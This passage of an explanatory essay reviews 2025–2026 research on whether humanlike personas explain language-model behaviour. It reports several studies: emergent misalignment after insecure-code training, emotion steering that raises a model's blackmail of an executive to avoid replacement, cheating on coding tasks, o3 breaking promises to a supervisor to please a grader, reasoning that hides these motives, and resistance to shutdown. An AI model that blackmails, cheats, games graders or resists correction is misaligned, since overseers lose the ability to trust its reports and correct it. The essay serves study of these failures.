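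The strongest support for the character explanation is that a model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The child may behave in much the same way in both cases but learns a different lesson.

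Human writing contains many villains, and further training on a few thousand examples can make an AI behave like one. This is a problem for the hope that an AI trained on human writing will be decent because most people are.

The effect is uneven, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the bad-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. It also cites an earlier test in which training Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no emergent misalignment.

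Training a model on text about villains isn't enough to make it act like one either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. Further training on the stories did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on questions and answers made from the same material did. One explanation is that a model can learn a great deal about villains without acting like one, and must also learn that the character giving the answers is the villain before it misbehaves.

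*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on bad code moves a model toward a darker character and also weakens its ability to keep its characters distinct. Thinking about how a malicious person behaves wouldn't help you predict the second effect.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the misbehaviour with only 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a similar fix can be superficial. It trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on up to 43,000 examples of good behaviour. The model did better and better on the standard test, but still misbehaved when its instructions put it back in a coding setting.

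### Desperation, anger and blackmail

If models learn to imitate people, they may also learn how emotions affect what people do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its internal activity on each emotion's stories to find a pattern for that emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering.

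In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers measured how often Alex blackmailed Kyle:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

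They found a similar effect in coding tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. Cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate" pattern was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly increased.

A little extra anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made Alex tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. You might have predicted this from knowing angry people, but not from the museum AI in the last section. That AI only compares its chances of success, so it would keep Kyle's secret for as long as the secret was useful.

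The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. They also stress that the results don't show that the model feels anything.

The likeness to human emotion is also limited. Somebody who has just been punched stays agitated for a while because of adrenaline, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude. The emotion patterns follow whatever is relevant to the words being processed, so they may reflect a sad character in a story and then return to the Assistant's situation. The model can recover the mood from earlier text, but you can't assume that it will stay angry for the reasons a person would.

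### Revenge and paperclips

Marks and colleagues use the persona account to revive a fear that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2001, that an AI might resent its makers. They suggest that an AI could acquire resentment without evolving it, by playing a humanlike character who believes people have mistreated it, and that it might then sabotage its developer. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as though it had moral status, whether or not it does. They haven't seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment toward Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

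The same reasoning makes gratitude from an AI more plausible than it was in 2001, but not dependable, since human writing describes many people who repay kindness badly.

A model can also copy what people have written about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips." The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded a wish for paperclips, and think the model took the idea from stories about dangerous AI. The paperclip maximiser was meant to illustrate a mind without human motives, but a language model can imitate it because people have written about it so often.

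They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the resulting assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made them behave better. Publishing a forecast of AI behavior may therefore slightly change that behavior.

### Where the likeness runs out

Language models also make mistakes that few people would. Some have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics, and researchers have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network's limitations. A novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C may have a character say so while still trying to write a believable person.

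That is reasonable, but it could make the persona account too easy to defend. Humanlike behaviour would support it, and strange behaviour would be explained as poor acting. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their account.

One of their own experiments comes close. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle (heads) or ask it to help poison a city's water (tails). They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model showed almost no such preference across many versions of the test.

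The Assistant has no control over the user's coin, so in a realistic account of the conversation the coin would land tails about half the time. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have acquired similar preferences of its own. They don't think their evidence shows which explanation is right.

### Pleasing the grader

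Post-training can also give a model aims that need not come from any character in its training text. If a grader decides which answers to reinforce, the model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of what its developers or users want. The two aims are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants,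 and never showed an AI acting on either, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task it could finish only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
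| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its word nine times in ten in the bottom right-hand result, but broke it almost as often when it thought the grader preferred that. If you had seen only the first result, you might have concluded that it was an honest character. The documents hadn't taught it to break promises, because it was already breaking them close to 87% of the time before it read them.

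The early and late versions had the same pretraining, so human writing alone can't explain the difference between them. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model was becoming more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

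This was a single training run, tested mostly on short coding tasks, and the researchers don't claim that every model will develop the same way, but they expect the problem to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make the persona account less useful, though they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when companies expanded post-training substantially.

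You could still compare the late version to a pupil who behaves only when the teacher is marking, because both have learned from somebody else's scoring. The comparison doesn't justify adding that the model fears punishment or wants the teacher to like it.

### Can you ask the model?

A model's account of its own motives is doubtful evidence, whereas you might give some weight to a person's explanation of why they broke a promise. In tests designed to reveal grader-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning but took actions aimed at it in 39–42% of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

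Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports a similar gap. When the researchers increased the "desperate" pattern, Claude cheated more often on coding tasks, but its reasoning could remain calm and methodical. The paper warns that training a model not to express emotion may teach it to hide these patterns without removing them.

Models trained to misbehave don't all describe themselves in the same way. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 on six kinds of bad example, including risky financial advice and insecure code. Some of the copies that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AIs. A human villain might also claim to be good, so the second group doesn't rule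 out a character, though it does mean that you can't identify the character by asking the model.

### Does a safe AI have to be humanlike?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that training on human text will give an AI human motives. Carlsmith (2025) sets out their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* They argue that training reinforces certain behaviour and leaves the AI with various strange drives that happened to produce that behaviour. The world that would best satisfy these drives would be practically worthless to humans, and a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to bring it about.

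Carlsmith partly disputes the first step. Natural selection couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, has learned what "honesty" means before post-training begins. Carlsmith admits that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, just as Bloogah could calculate Fred's score and still prefer the slime mould. But he thinks training is more likely to build a motive around a concept the model already has.

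He also complains that pessimists count an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. In the cases of power-seeking he had seen, the AIs mostly pursued goals that people could recognise, such as finishing a task. None had yet gone rogue to pursue a bizarre long-term goal.

Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that an AI's real motives are alien. His main reply is that they may not have to be humanlike. An image classifier can identify cats reliably without seeing them as people do, even if some trick pictures fool it. Likewise, an AI might follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power for reasons that would seem odd to us. It would need to do this only in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

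This is a useful correction to both sides, because showing that an AI's motives are strange doesn't show that they will lead to disaster. But strange motives are harder to predict in a new situation, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and a cat classifier has nothing to gain from fooling its testers. He says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous." (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he was speaking only for himself.)

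Another approach is to reproduce the causes of human kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses giving a future brain-like AI something like people's innate social and moral drives. This would justify human analogies much more directly than training on descriptions of those drives does, but nobody yet knows what code would produce the drives.

Anthropic has chosen to write a character for Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and is used in its training. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model for what an AI assistant can be. They want Claude to have some traits rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off and working with many copies of itself. Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got an earlier Claude model to recite a document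 about its character that it seemed to have learned during training.

The constitution tells Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values for now, because training may have given it flawed values. Anthropic therefore doesn't assume that a humanlike character will be good.

The company also argues that refusing all human comparisons can lead developers to miss what drives a model's behaviour. Developers who wouldn't use the word "desperate", for example, might have missed the pattern that made Claude cheat. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of a related error, anthropocentric bias, in judgements about what language models can do. People may deny that a model has an ability because something incidental made it fail a test, or because it succeeds by a method that humans don't use. For example, a model that wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9 may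 still be able to do mathematics.

### A test for any analogy

You can test a human analogy by asking what shared cause would make both the person and the AI behave this way, and what observation would show that the analogy is wrong.

| Analogy | Possible shared cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It will cut corners under pressure, as a desperate person might | The model learned from human writing how desperate people act | Changing its "desperate" pattern doesn't affect how often it cheats |
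| It will keep its promises, as an honest person would | Post-training selected a character based on honest people | It breaks them when it believes the grader prefers that |
| It will work for approval, as some pupils do | Somebody else's scores shaped what both of them do | Changing its beliefs about the grader doesn't change its behaviour |
| It will be kind because it is as clever as we are | None, because intelligence doesn't supply a goal | A clever model behaves cruelly |

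The first and third analogies have passed tests of this kind in particular models, but the second failed in the late version of o3. An analogy that passes in one model may fail in its successor if the developers change the training.

The questions are most useful when several causes could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model tries to avoid being switched off. It may be copying people who fear death, or fictional AIs that fight back. It may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, or it may expect a grader to reward finishing at any cost. You could tell it that a copy will complete the work equally well. If it then stops resisting, it was probably protecting the task. If it keeps resisting, you could retrain it without the stories about rebellious AIs, or change what it believes the grader wants, and see which change reduces the resistance.
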